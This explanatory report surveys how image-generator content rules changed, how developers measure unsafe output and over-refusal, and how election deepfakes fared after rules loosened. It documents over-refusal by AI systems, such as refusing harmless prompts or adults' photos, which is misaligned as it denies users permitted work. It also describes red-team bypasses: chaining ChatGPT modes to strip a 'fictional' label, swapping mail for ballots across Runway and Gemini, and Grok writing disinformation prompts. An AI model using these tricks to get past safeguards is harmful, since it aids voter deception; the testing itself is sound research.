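OpenAI had not released the mode by September 2026. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that the mode had no launch date and that ChatGPT's limits on erotica still applied. OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 changes to the Model Spec doesn't mention adult sexual content.

Even if the mode had launched, it would have covered only text conversations and kept the restrictions on explicit images, audio and video, according to the news site Parameter. That limit makes sense given OpenAI's stated worry about deepfakes. Unlike an erotic story about invented people, a photorealistic image can resemble a real person, or someone who may be under 18.

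Age checks were a condition of the adult mode, but OpenAI ended up using age mainly to restrict teenagers. In December 2025 it added principles to the Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17, such as refusing sexualised or violent roleplay. In August 2026 it launched a stricter teen mode. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI would try to enrol all young users automatically. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, notes that the mode tightens limits on explicit sexual and graphic content, and criticises OpenAI for leaving adults with features it knows are harmful.

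Age estimates are safer for applying a teen mode than for unlocking an adult mode. If an estimate wrongly classes a 15-year-old as an adult, the teenager gets the ordinary ChatGPT, which still refuses to write erotica, whereas an adult mode that relied on the same estimate would have written it for them.

### Living artists' styles

In October 2023, OpenAI made DALL·E 3 refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist and added a blocklist of names. Naming an artist in a prompt could produce a picture resembling that artist's work, which had raised concerns among creative people. OpenAI's example of how a name affects a picture is a "Picasso-inspired cat", but the refusal didn't cover Picasso's style because he died in 1973.

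OpenAI was more lenient with Sora, rewriting prompts that asked for a living artist's style instead of refusing them, so the user could still get a video. The company noted that artists have long built on each other's styles, but it chose a conservative approach while it learned how creative people used Sora. In March 2025, it went back to refusing such prompts for ChatGPT images and gave much the same reason.

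The 2025 rule covered artists but not studios. Users spent the launch week making pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, whose films owe much of their look to one of its founders, Hayao Miyazaki, who was alive at the time. Read literally, the rule blocked a request for Miyazaki's style and allowed one for Ghibli's, even if the two pictures came out the same.

A filter can easily enforce this rule by looking for names. But the rule gives artists rather weak protection, because a user can describe an illustrator's colours and brushwork without naming the illustrator. It protects artists known mainly through a studio even less.

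It is unclear whether ChatGPT still refuses requests for a living artist's style. The April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 doesn't mention artists' styles. The October 2025 Model Spec requires models to respect creators' intellectual property, but its examples are song lyrics and a paywalled news article.

### Children

Sexual content involving minors is the only category that the Model Spec prohibits in all circumstances, whether the children are real or fictional. The Model Spec lets models translate or summarise some other kinds of forbidden material when the user already has the text, but not this kind. Models may still discuss the subject in non-graphic ways, for sex education or when someone describes abuse they have suffered.

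Google's guidelines for Gemini similarly rule out anything that exploits or sexualises children. OpenAI has kept its own ban and strengthened enforcement. It removes child abuse material from its training data so that models don't learn to produce it. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026), OpenAI announced a new detection tool and measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help.

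The rules on ordinary pictures of children have changed more. DALL·E 2's ban on uploading realistic faces covered children and adults, and the DALL·E 3 system card has no section on children. OpenAI wrote separate rules for children once its products could animate or edit a photo convincingly.

| Product | Could users describe a realistic child in text? | Could users start from a photo of a real child? |
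|---|---|---|
| Sora, December 2024 | Yes, with stricter filters | No |
| ChatGPT, March 2025 | Yes, subject to other policies | No |
| Sora, March 2026 | Not covered in the March announcement | Yes, with an attestation and the strictest limits |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Not covered in the system card | Not covered in the system card |

Under Sora's first rules, a text prompt that mentioned a child triggered much stricter filters for sexual content, violence and self-harm. Sora might therefore refuse a battle scene with a child in it but accept the same scene with adults. In ChatGPT, OpenAI barred edits to photos of children, but promised at the time to look at whether it could safely allow them later.

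The clearest loosening came in March 2026, when Sora began accepting photos that included children. OpenAI had refused such photos even in the 2024 likeness pilot, and it published no test results to explain the change.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has also dropped ChatGPT's ban on editing photos of children. The Images 2.0 system card says OpenAI runs several sets of tests for high-risk categories involving minors, but it neither repeats the ban nor withdraws it, so the mother from the first section would have to upload her birthday photo to find out.

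### A new rule for biology

The rules on weapons-related images became stricter as the models improved. In 2023, red teamers asked DALL·E 3 for diagrams and visual instructions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found minimal risk because the system refused some requests, its pictures were scientifically wrong, and building a weapon would also have required materials and equipment that are hard to get.

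The models' inaccuracy was a useful but unplanned safeguard, and it was bound to fade as they improved. By March 2025, ChatGPT could draw instructional diagrams with legible text. OpenAI listed weapons schematics among the new risks and addressed them under a general policy against instructions for illegal activities.

ChatGPT Images 2.0 had considerably more world knowledge and could search the web before generating an image. Before the model launched in April 2026, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous biological or chemical substances. It then asked a bioweapons expert to judge the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert found the images accurate enough that they could help a novice.

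OpenAI responded by choosing safeguards as if the model had high capability in biology. It adapted its existing text policy on biological risks for images, and a monitoring model now applies the adapted policy to everything users upload and the generator produces. The company also reviews conversations afterwards and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images in this risk category and found that its recall and precision were comparable to those of the equivalent text checks. It didn't publish either figure, so outsiders can't tell how many dangerous images the monitor misses or how many harmless ones, such as a biology teacher's diagram, it blocks.

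The new rule was narrow from the start. In 2022 OpenAI had blocked all uploads of realistic faces because it couldn't reliably identify the harmful ones. By 2026 it had a monitor that could reason about a written policy, so it didn't need to ban pictures of microbes.

The Model Spec also treats weapons instructions differently from hate symbols. It bars detailed instructions even for informational or historical questions. Working instructions written for a historian would be just as useful to a terrorist.

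### What separates the bans that gave way?

Severity of harm, legal exposure and ease of enforcement could each explain which bans OpenAI narrowed. The record counts against some of these explanations, but it can't prove any of them because it covers only a few categories, nearly all from one company.

Severity explains the firmest rules well, but not the milder cases. OpenAI has tightened its safeguards against child sexual abuse and biological weapons, which are among the worst harms a generator could contribute to. But in March 2025 it dropped its ban on images of presidents while refusing to imitate living illustrators, even though a convincing fake photo of a president does more damage than an imitation of an illustrator.

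Legal risk could explain the ban on sexual images of children, which are illegal in most countries, but it explains the other categories poorly. OpenAI relaxed its rule on hate symbols even though Germany restricts the display of swastikas, though OpenAI's exceptions closely resemble Germany's, which cover purposes such as art and teaching. OpenAI also shelved written erotica for adults, which is legal in many countries.

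Fear of lawsuits is an even weaker explanation for the rule on artists. Copyright generally protects particular works, not styles, so a painter has little to sue over when someone imitates their style. A film studio has famous characters to defend and can afford more lawyers, so if OpenAI had mainly wanted to avoid being sued, it would have protected Ghibli first.

If ease of enforcement had decided the matter, hate symbols should have been among the last bans to go. OpenAI tested ChatGPT's 2025 image safeguards on prompts from human red teamers and reported separate scores by category. With all safeguards switched on, the scores imply the following error rates:

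| Category | Produced images that broke the rules | Refused acceptable requests |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, abuse and hate | 4.8% | 20.5% |
| Erotic content | 2.1% | 11.6% |

OpenAI made more mistakes of both kinds in the category where it had relaxed its rules. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of prompts differed and hate symbols were only part of the first category. The errors are also partly due to the relaxation, since a rule with exceptions for context is harder to apply than a flat ban.

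Ease of enforcement helps explain where OpenAI drew its new lines. Software can easily tell an uploaded photo from a typed description, and it can find a painter's name in a prompt. These checks substitute for much harder judgments, such as whether a child in a picture is real or whether an image exploits someone's work.

A better predictor of which bans were narrowed may be whether a good purpose can make the content harmless. A swastika in a textbook, a cartoon of a president and a grandmother's edited family photo all do little harm. No purpose makes sexual images of children or working weapons instructions harmless.

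Adult erotica and artists' styles don't fit this pattern, because OpenAI refused them even though both have many harmless uses. Both faced organised or influential opposition. Artists had objected to the imitation of their styles, and OpenAI's own staff, advisers and investors objected to the adult mode. History teachers who wanted swastikas for worksheets faced no comparable opposition, at least judging by the reasons OpenAI published.

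## How do developers measure the risk that remains?

Whatever rules a developer sets, the system will let some forbidden images through and refuse some permitted ones. Residual risk is the harm that can still be expected with all the safeguards in place. Nobody can measure that harm before launch, so developers run tests and count errors instead.

Developers usually run prompts designed to provoke forbidden images through the safety stack. An AI model, or less often a person, then grades the results. A full report gives one figure for outputs that broke the rules and another for permitted requests that were refused.

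### Three tests of GPT-4o's image generator

OpenAI published both numbers for the image generator it launched in March 2025. It measured them on three sets of prompts. Outside red teamers wrote the first set by hand, and OpenAI converted thousands of their conversations into an automated test. OpenAI generated the second set from its own policies, with and without uploaded images. The third set contained text prompts meant to reflect real-world use. OpenAI ran each set once with only prompt and output blocking, and once with the chat model also free to refuse.

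On the red teamers' prompts, adding chat refusals raised the "not unsafe" score from 0.955 to 0.971 and cut the "not over-refused" score from 0.941 to 0.856. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the error rates:

| Prompts | Safeguards | Unsafe output | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| External red teamers | Blocking only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| External red teamers | Blocking and chat refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |
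| Automated red teaming | Blocking only | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Automated red teaming | Blocking and chat refusals | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | Blocking only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Real-world scenarios | Blocking and chat refusals | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On the red teamers' prompts, chat refusals cut unsafe outputs by about a third and more than doubled over-refusals. OpenAI didn't say whether it calculated both rates over the same prompts. If it did, for every 1,000 conversations the chat model prevented 16 unsafe outputs and wrongly refused 85 more requests, or about five more wrong refusals for each unsafe output prevented. The same calculation gives a ratio of more than eleven to one on the automated set and about one to one on the real-world set.

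Whether the chat model should refuse five acceptable images to stop one violating image depends on what the images show. Stopping a sexual deepfake is worth refusing five jokes, but stopping a slightly gory cartoon isn't worth refusing five history lessons. The scores don't reflect this difference.

Oddly, the real-world set had the highest rate of unsafe output. At that rate, about one image in 15 across all of ChatGPT's traffic would have broken OpenAI's rules, which is hard to believe. OpenAI drew the prompts from across its safety categories, so the set probably contained a much higher share of risky requests than normal use. That doesn't explain why its rate was higher than that of the red teamers' set. Perhaps the safeguards were better at spotting deliberate attacks than forbidden requests in everyday language, but OpenAI didn't offer an explanation. The set also contained only text,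 so it didn't test how well the system handled edits to uploaded photos.

Some of the category scores rest on very few examples. In the category of instructions for illicit activities, the red teamers' set had 25 examples and a safety score of 0.999. No number of passes out of 25 gives exactly 0.999, so presumably all 25 passed and OpenAI adjusted the figure. Even if all 25 passed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 11%. The automated set had 309 examples in this category, so its error rate of 2.3% is a much better guide.

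### Sora and Sora 2

For the first Sora, OpenAI tested its filters for nudity and suggestive content on about 200 rule-breaking samples. The filters stopped 97.25% at the prompt stage and 97.59% with the output check included, so about five samples got through. OpenAI gave no over-refusal rate for this test, but it reported both recall and precision for a filter against deceptive election videos. That filter caught 98.23% of the deceptive prompts in a synthetic set of about 500, and 88.80% of the prompts it flagged were deceptive, so about one flag in nine was a false alarm.

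The test for Sora 2 was more thorough. OpenAI ran thousands of red-team prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model, meaning one without trained-in refusals, so that the safety stack had plenty of forbidden videos to catch. The stack then scanned the frames, captions and audio transcripts. For sexual content without a real person's likeness, it scored 96.04% for blocking unsafe videos and 96.20% for letting acceptable ones through. With a real person's likeness, the scores were 98.40% and 97.60%. Here are the error rates for all six categories:

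| Category | Unsafe videos missed | Acceptable videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content, real person's likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

Sora 2 made fewer errors of both kinds on prompts about real people. A stricter threshold alone can't produce that result. OpenAI had added classifiers for videos of real people, which may have helped, but these prompts may also have been easier to judge. The company didn't publish the number of prompts in each category.

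None of the six categories covers OpenAI's main promise under Sora 2's opt-in rule, that real people would appear only if they had enrolled. A video of an unenrolled neighbour shoplifting contains no sex, gore, self-harm, extremism or politics, so it could pass all six tests. OpenAI said it had safeguards against such videos but didn't report how often those safeguards failed.

### Why two modes of ChatGPT Images 2.0 had almost the same score

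In April 2026 OpenAI reported separate results for two modes of ChatGPT Images 2.0. Instant mode draws the picture straight away, while thinking mode first reasons about the request and can use tools such as web search. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus determined whether the image broke the rules. OpenAI then checked whether its prompt and image filters would have caught the images that did.

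| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Caught in total (recall) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outputs, as a share of all images | 3,085 (99.1%) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

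Judged by recall, thinking mode looks much worse, because its filters missed one forbidden image in eight instead of one in 25. But a user is exposed to a forbidden image only if the model draws it and the filters miss it, so the two rates have to be multiplied:

- Instant mode: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.87% of attempts
- Thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.84% of attempts

OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn a harmful request into a safe picture, so it drew fewer forbidden images in the first place. The prompt check by itself would have caught 77.2% of the forbidden images in instant mode but only 47.8% in thinking mode, probably because thinking mode had already avoided the more obvious cases, leaving prompts that looked more innocent.

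In a million such attempts, about 8,700 forbidden images would get through in instant mode and about 8,400 in thinking mode. That difference could easily be due to chance. Instant mode had only 27 misses, so its true figure could easily be anywhere from about 6,000 to 13,000. The thinking-mode figure may be less certain than its 58 misses suggest, because OpenAI got the larger sample by running the same 3,112 prompts more than once.

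OpenAI designed every prompt in the test to produce a forbidden image, so these figures don't predict how many such images ordinary users will see. If people made 2 million images a day, as they did with DALL·E 2 in September 2022, and one request in 1,000 were as adversarial as the test prompts, about 17 forbidden images a day would get through. If one request in 100 were that adversarial, the number would be about 170. OpenAI hasn't published the real share of adversarial requests, so outsiders can't turn the test result into a daily count.

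A user who keeps trying is also more likely to succeed than the rate per attempt implies, and the people most likely to cause harm are among the most likely to keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.87% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 58% chance of getting at least one forbidden image. In practice, some prompts will fail every time, and OpenAI can suspend the accounts of people who keep trying.

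OpenAI didn't report over-refusals for Images 2.0. In instant mode, 2,427 of the test images broke no rule, and the company could have reported how many of them its filters would have blocked. This matters because a model can get a good safety score in large part by refusing requests. *UniSAFE* (2026) found that most of the non-harmful results from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 in its tests were refusals.

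Thinking mode makes over-refusal harder to count because the user may get a picture that isn't what they asked for. If the system turns a permitted battle scene into soldiers having lunch, the test records a safe output. A complete test would also check whether the picture matched the request.

### Comparing one release with the next

OpenAI's failure rates are hard to compare across reports because the same model scored differently on different tests. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that 0.87% of attempts with Images 2.0 produced a forbidden image that went undetected. In September, the two models behind Images 2.5 scored 1.09% and 1.41%, which were higher than that April figure but lower than the 1.64% that Images 2.0 scored on the September test. OpenAI didn't explain why the Images 2.0 rate had almost doubled. The new prompts may have been harder, or the company may have changed the grading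 or the safeguards.

Both new models did better than the old one on the September test, but the reduction in unsafe images shown was not statistically significant. For extremism, the rate of unsafe images fell from 2.56% to zero, but the published percentages fit a set of just 39 prompts, in which 2.56% would be a single image. OpenAI warned that sample sizes varied between categories but didn't publish them. As in April, it gave no over-refusal rate.

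Because the test changes between releases, outsiders can't use these reports to track the effect of a looser rule over time. They would need results for the old and new rules on the same prompts. A changed rule also changes which images count as violations. The same caricature of a president that failed under the DALL·E 3 rule would pass under the March 2025 rule.

### Who bears the errors of an age check?

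An average error rate doesn't show whose requests the system gets wrong. OpenAI's age classifiers, which enforce its rules on photos of children, are the clearest published example. The company tested the classifier for Sora on 4,974 images:

| Type of image | Number of images | Labelled as a real child | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 2.1% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% |
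| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 0.7% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% |

The error rates here come from the counts, because OpenAI seems to have swapped the accuracy figures for the two groups of adults.

The classifier was good at finding real children but often mistook fictitious ones for them. If the test images were typical, an illustrator animating a cartoon child would have been wrongly refused about three times in ten, and someone using a photo of an adult about once in 38 attempts. Its overall precision was 81%, but would have been 97% without the fictitious children. A developer can therefore change the precision score substantially by changing how many fictitious children the test includes.

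In March 2025, ChatGPT's classifier made most of its errors on young-looking adults. OpenAI measured a recall of 0.97 for photorealistic children and 0.776 for photorealistic adults, which means the classifier missed about 33 of 1,113 children and mislabelled about 206 of 919 adults. It recognised 99% of photorealistic people as people, so it must have labelled most of those 206 adults as children. Since ChatGPT refused to edit photos of children, about one in five adults in the test would have been unable to edit a photo of themselves.

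This caution is defensible because exposing a child to sexual or humiliating edits is far worse than refusing an adult a new hairstyle. But the refusals aren't spread evenly among adults. A 60-year-old will almost never be mistaken for a child, so a 20-year-old's chance of refusal is probably well above one in five. When OpenAI launched Sora, it acknowledged research showing that age-prediction models can underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups. It didn't publish error rates by race for either classifier, so a young adult from one of those groups can't tell how often to expect a refusal.

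### Outside tests of over-refusal

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *OVERT*, the first large test of over-refusal in image generators. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. They ran a sample of these and a set of harmful prompts through five systems. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or produced a harmless picture.

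| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, programmers' interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts. The rank correlation between safety and these refusals was 0.898, where 1 would mean that they always rose together. But the trade-off isn't fixed, since DALL·E 3's API was safer than both Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and refused fewer harmless prompts than either.

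DALL·E 3 appears twice in the table because its results depended heavily on how people accessed it. In ChatGPT, its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts was about 15 percentage points higher, but its refusal rate for harmless prompts was also 33 points higher. Cheng and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had set stricter filters there for the general public. In the category of illegal activities, ChatGPT refused a larger share of harmless prompts (74%) than harmful ones (67%). For example, it rejected a scene from a video game about smuggling but accepted a realistic scene of people planning the same crime.

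The 51.7% figure comes from a test of difficult cases, because the researchers kept only prompts that another AI model tended to refuse. It therefore does not measure how often an ordinary user will be refused. The researchers also applied their own standard of harm. For example, they treated educational use of copyrighted material as harmless, but a developer might forbid it, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

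The team also tried rewriting the refused prompts in milder language. For prompts about illegal activities, this cut ChatGPT's refusals from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. So a developer that rewrites requests can report far fewer refusals while giving many users a picture they didn't want.

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested edits to existing pictures. They paired 660 images with nine instructions each, some neutral, some meant to make the picture safer and some harmful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image blocked 14.0% of the benign edits, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini blocked 11.5%. On a separate set of 200 everyday photos, the rates were 3.6% and 0.7%.

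Part of that drop occurs because the higher rates include attempts to blur or tone down harmful pictures, which both systems refused about a fifth of the time. The everyday set contained no harmful pictures. Counting only safe pictures, the refusal rate fell from 10.9% in the main set to 3.6% in the everyday set for Google, and from 7.0% to 0.7% for OpenAI. The subject of a photo still made a large difference. The safe pictures in the main set came from categories such as violence and politics, so the systems were probably more likely to refuse a photo of a peaceful protest than a photo of a dog.

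Both systems responded more to the instruction than to the picture. They blocked more than 80% of harmful instructions but less than a quarter of neutral instructions applied to harmful pictures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a system should refuse to brighten an existing violent photo. Both systems were much more likely to block edits to sexual images than edits to other harmful pictures, probably because developers have worked on nudity detectors for many years.

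Models also refuse some subjects more often than others. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of prompts overall, 44.0% of those about race and 29.9% of those about religion. The refused prompts included a neutral request about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. Some of the prompts barely describe a picture, so a text answer isn't always unreasonable, but OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to return an image for only 0.3% of the same prompts. Google partly blamed an overcautious model for its problems with images of people in 2024, and these results suggest that it hadn't fully solved the problem two years later.

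*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern for politics, where systems refused prompts about countries such as China and Russia far more often than equivalent prompts about Western countries. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) examined prompts that queer artists had given DALL·E 3. Words such as "kink", "body" and "police" were associated with rejection, and "safe" and "officer" with acceptance. The study wasn't a full audit, and some of the rejected prompts may have broken OpenAI's rules. But if a filter reacts to such words, artists who work on sexuality or criticise the police will trigger it much more often than landscape artists.

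### From error rates to harm

Even an accurate error rate counts a mild failure the same as a severe one. The 27 images that OpenAI's filters missed in April could all have been gory cartoons, or they could have included a sexual deepfake of a real person. The September results are divided by category, which helps, but each category still combines mild and severe cases. Independent tests usually have the same problem. *InGuard* (2026), from a research group at Alibaba, notes that existing benchmarks record which risks a prompt carries and how often it produces them, but not how severe each risk is. The group built a set of prompts with graded levels of sexual and gory content.

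The same research shows how much the choice of prompts matters. The image model FLUX.2-klein produced risky images 1.24% of the time on one benchmark's sexual prompts and 52.78% of the time on another's, with the same grader used for both. If a developer publishes only one such number, from prompts it chose itself, readers can't tell whether a low rate is due to a safe model or easy prompts.

Most of these tests also look for pictures that are harmful in themselves, so they can miss a forged medical certificate, which contains nothing shocking. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 669 requests for images that could help someone cause harm, such as fabricated records and fake app screens. The 11 generators tested refused an average of 2.45% of the requests. GPT Image 2 had the highest refusal rate, at 5.38%. AI judges scored 94.6% of the images it produced above 4 out of 5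 for how fully they showed the harmful content requested.

OpenAI, by contrast, reported a 99% safe-output rate for Images 2.0. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because some of the researchers' requests may not have broken OpenAI's rules, and the researchers may not have tested the model with ChatGPT's full safety stack. Zhu and colleagues also say that their scores don't measure actual harm or how often people make such requests. Still, the results show that a system can do very well on its developer's test and poorly on a test of what its pictures could be used for.

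Every score also depends on the grader. OpenAI's consensus of ten judgements should remove random errors, but it won't help if the grader consistently misses some kind of violation. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compared three moderation systems with human labels. When OpenAI's system flagged an image as sexual, it was right 98.2% of the time, but on stereotypes the systems did little better than guessing. A grader with similar accuracy would give trustworthy scores for nudity but nearly meaningless ones for stereotypes.

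Recognising real people is difficult too. For *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 14 AI models as graders that had to recognise celebrities, fictional characters and logos. On 14,809 images, the best model was right 67.7% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 53.5% of the time. Using that model as the grader, they found that image generators produced recognisable celebrities much less often than recognisable characters or logos, although the generators refused celebrity prompts less often than most other kinds. This may be because the generators draw celebrities poorly or because the grader fails to recognise them. If the grader misses celebrities, a developer using it to test an opt-out list could seriously overestimate how well the list works.

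Even a better grader couldn't tell from a picture whether the people in it had consented. To measure how often a system depicts people without their consent, a developer would have to ask them or check a record of their permission.

The tests also stop when the user receives the image, before most of the harm happens. In the September test, OpenAI counted about 90% of the results for adversarial political prompts as safe images. Many may be harmless, but the grader couldn't know how users would caption or share them. The tests also count each fake they record as a miss equally, regardless of how many people go on to see or believe it.

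Counting images also obscures how the harm is divided among people. Suppose a filter misses 100 degrading pictures. They could show 100 strangers once each, or classmates could have made all of them of one teenager over several weeks. The error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the teenager suffers sustained harassment. A developer could detect this by looking for the same face across many requests, but that would involve building a face-recognition system for people who never agreed to be in it. Counting complaints by victim would avoid that problem but miss everyone who never learns that the pictures exist.

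## What happened after the rules were loosened?

Developers rarely publish results for the same prompts before and after a rule changes, but outsiders can run that test. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, did so in 2026 with prompts for election disinformation. Its tests show what image generators will make, while fact-checks and counts of campaign ads give some idea of what people used. In three episodes, a company let users depict real people and then had to retreat.

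### The Brennan Center's two rounds of tests

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the first round, which was part of a study that ran from February to August. The researchers worked from false claims that return at every US election, such as ballot stuffing and mass voting by ineligible people. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an interview with Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, about how the researchers got their prompts. They asked the main chatbots to help design convincing fakes, and then to write 100 prompts that anyone could paste into an image tool. Most chatbots refused the second request. xAI's Grok wrote all 100, with a warning that some of the results could lead to civil unrest.

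All six image generators in the study produced some convincing fakes. These included a person pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a government memo about millions of supposedly ineligible voters, and an invented raid on people registering voters. The safeguards on text worked much better. Six chatbots rejected every false election claim the researchers put to them, even when pressed.

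The team reran its image prompts in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real improvement at only one company, OpenAI. The table combines Ahmed's account with a summary in EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Made cartoons, or refused |
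| Gemini | Made fakes with a visible watermark | Made more realistic fakes with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
| Three others | Made some convincing fakes | Changed little |

The spring tests also showed how users could get past a partial refusal. ChatGPT's slower, more deliberate mode wouldn't make a realistic Homeland Security memo, but it offered a version marked as fictional. The researchers accepted the offer, then gave the result to ChatGPT's fast mode, which removed the mark when asked. By October, the fast mode drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower mode refused to make it at all.

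A similar trick used tools from two companies. When the researchers asked the generator Runway for someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. They then uploaded that picture to Gemini and told it to change the mail to ballots, and it did. A developer's own test could easily have scored Runway's picture as safe, since it showed no election fraud.

The two rounds of testing are better evidence about OpenAI than about Meta. Image generators can respond differently to the same prompt, so a system that refuses a request half the time has a one-in-four chance of refusing it in April and granting it in October, even if its rules haven't changed. This random variation could explain Meta's result for the fake executive order. OpenAI's system repeatedly responded the same way to election fraud prompts, and that response matched a rule the company had just announced.

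That announcement came on 20 October, two days before Ahmed and Doyle published their results. The Brennan Center had contacted all the major AI companies in August, when its first study came out. Norden told Hendrix that those it had reached were receptive. The study may have contributed to the new rule, although OpenAI didn't mention it.

Some of the differences may also come from new models rather than new rules, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September. The tests covered only deceptive prompts, so they can't show whether ChatGPT also refused harmless prompts more often.

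### Where the cartoon rule stops

ChatGPT's new safeguard worked less well for other testers. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, asked for a security-camera shot of someone emptying a backpack of ballots into a bin outside a polling place in Duluth, Minnesota. ChatGPT drew a cartoon instead, but made it photorealistic when Pearl asked. It had earlier refused the same follow-up from a CNET reporter, whose picture showed immigration agents at a polling place. Gemini, one of the two generators that the Brennan Center thought had got worse, refused Pearl's original prompt.

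These are single attempts, so they don't overturn the Brennan Center's findings, but they show that giving each company one verdict can leave out a lot. OpenAI's head of elections, Josh Lawson, told CNET that the aim was to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image" and add friction for bad actors, but one extra sentence adds little friction.

OpenAI should be able to close this gap. You can tell from the finished image whether it is photorealistic and whether it shows ballots in a bin, so output blocking could enforce the rule no matter how the user produced the image.

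The limited scope of the rule is harder to fix. On 28 October, six days after the Brennan Center praised OpenAI, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator had produced false images about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites. Its result is compatible with the Brennan Center's because the two groups requested different images. The cartoon rule covers only pictures about elections and voting, so a fake photo of a candidate in an embarrassing situation falls under the general safeguards on likeness and deception.

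DALL·E 3's ban on public figures used to cover this kind of picture. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) found that ChatGPT also readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders.

The older bans also let some prohibited content through. For *Fake Image Factories*, published in early 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran 40 prompts through four image tools, including ChatGPT Plus, and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. But ChatGPT did refuse some requests it later granted. In August 2024, Michigan Public reported that ChatGPT Plus wouldn't draw someone stuffing a ballot drop box, on the grounds that the picture could seem to promote or depict election fraud.

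### What people used in the midterms

The midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first US national elections after OpenAI and Google loosened their rules on images of real people. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts the spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 total and attributes 90% of the ads to groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The ratio is so large mainly because campaigns spent very little on such ads in 2024, less than about $62,000 going by these figures.

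*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI. At $137 million, the average is about $620,000 per ad. That total covers the promotion of each whole ad, even if AI supplied only one background shot, so it doesn't measure how much campaigns spent on deception.

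Some of the ads invented scenes with real people. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes the New York Times on Republican groups that used AI to show their opponents next to polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) lists props including defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. Viewers would probably take the board game as a joke, but might well believe a scene with Clinton. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

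Looser rules at OpenAI or Google did not necessarily cause the increase. The totals count ads that contain AI material, regardless of which generator made it, and campaigns can choose among many generators, including models they run on their own computers without safeguards. Better and cheaper video tools would probably have brought a large increase even if every rule from 2024 had stayed in place.

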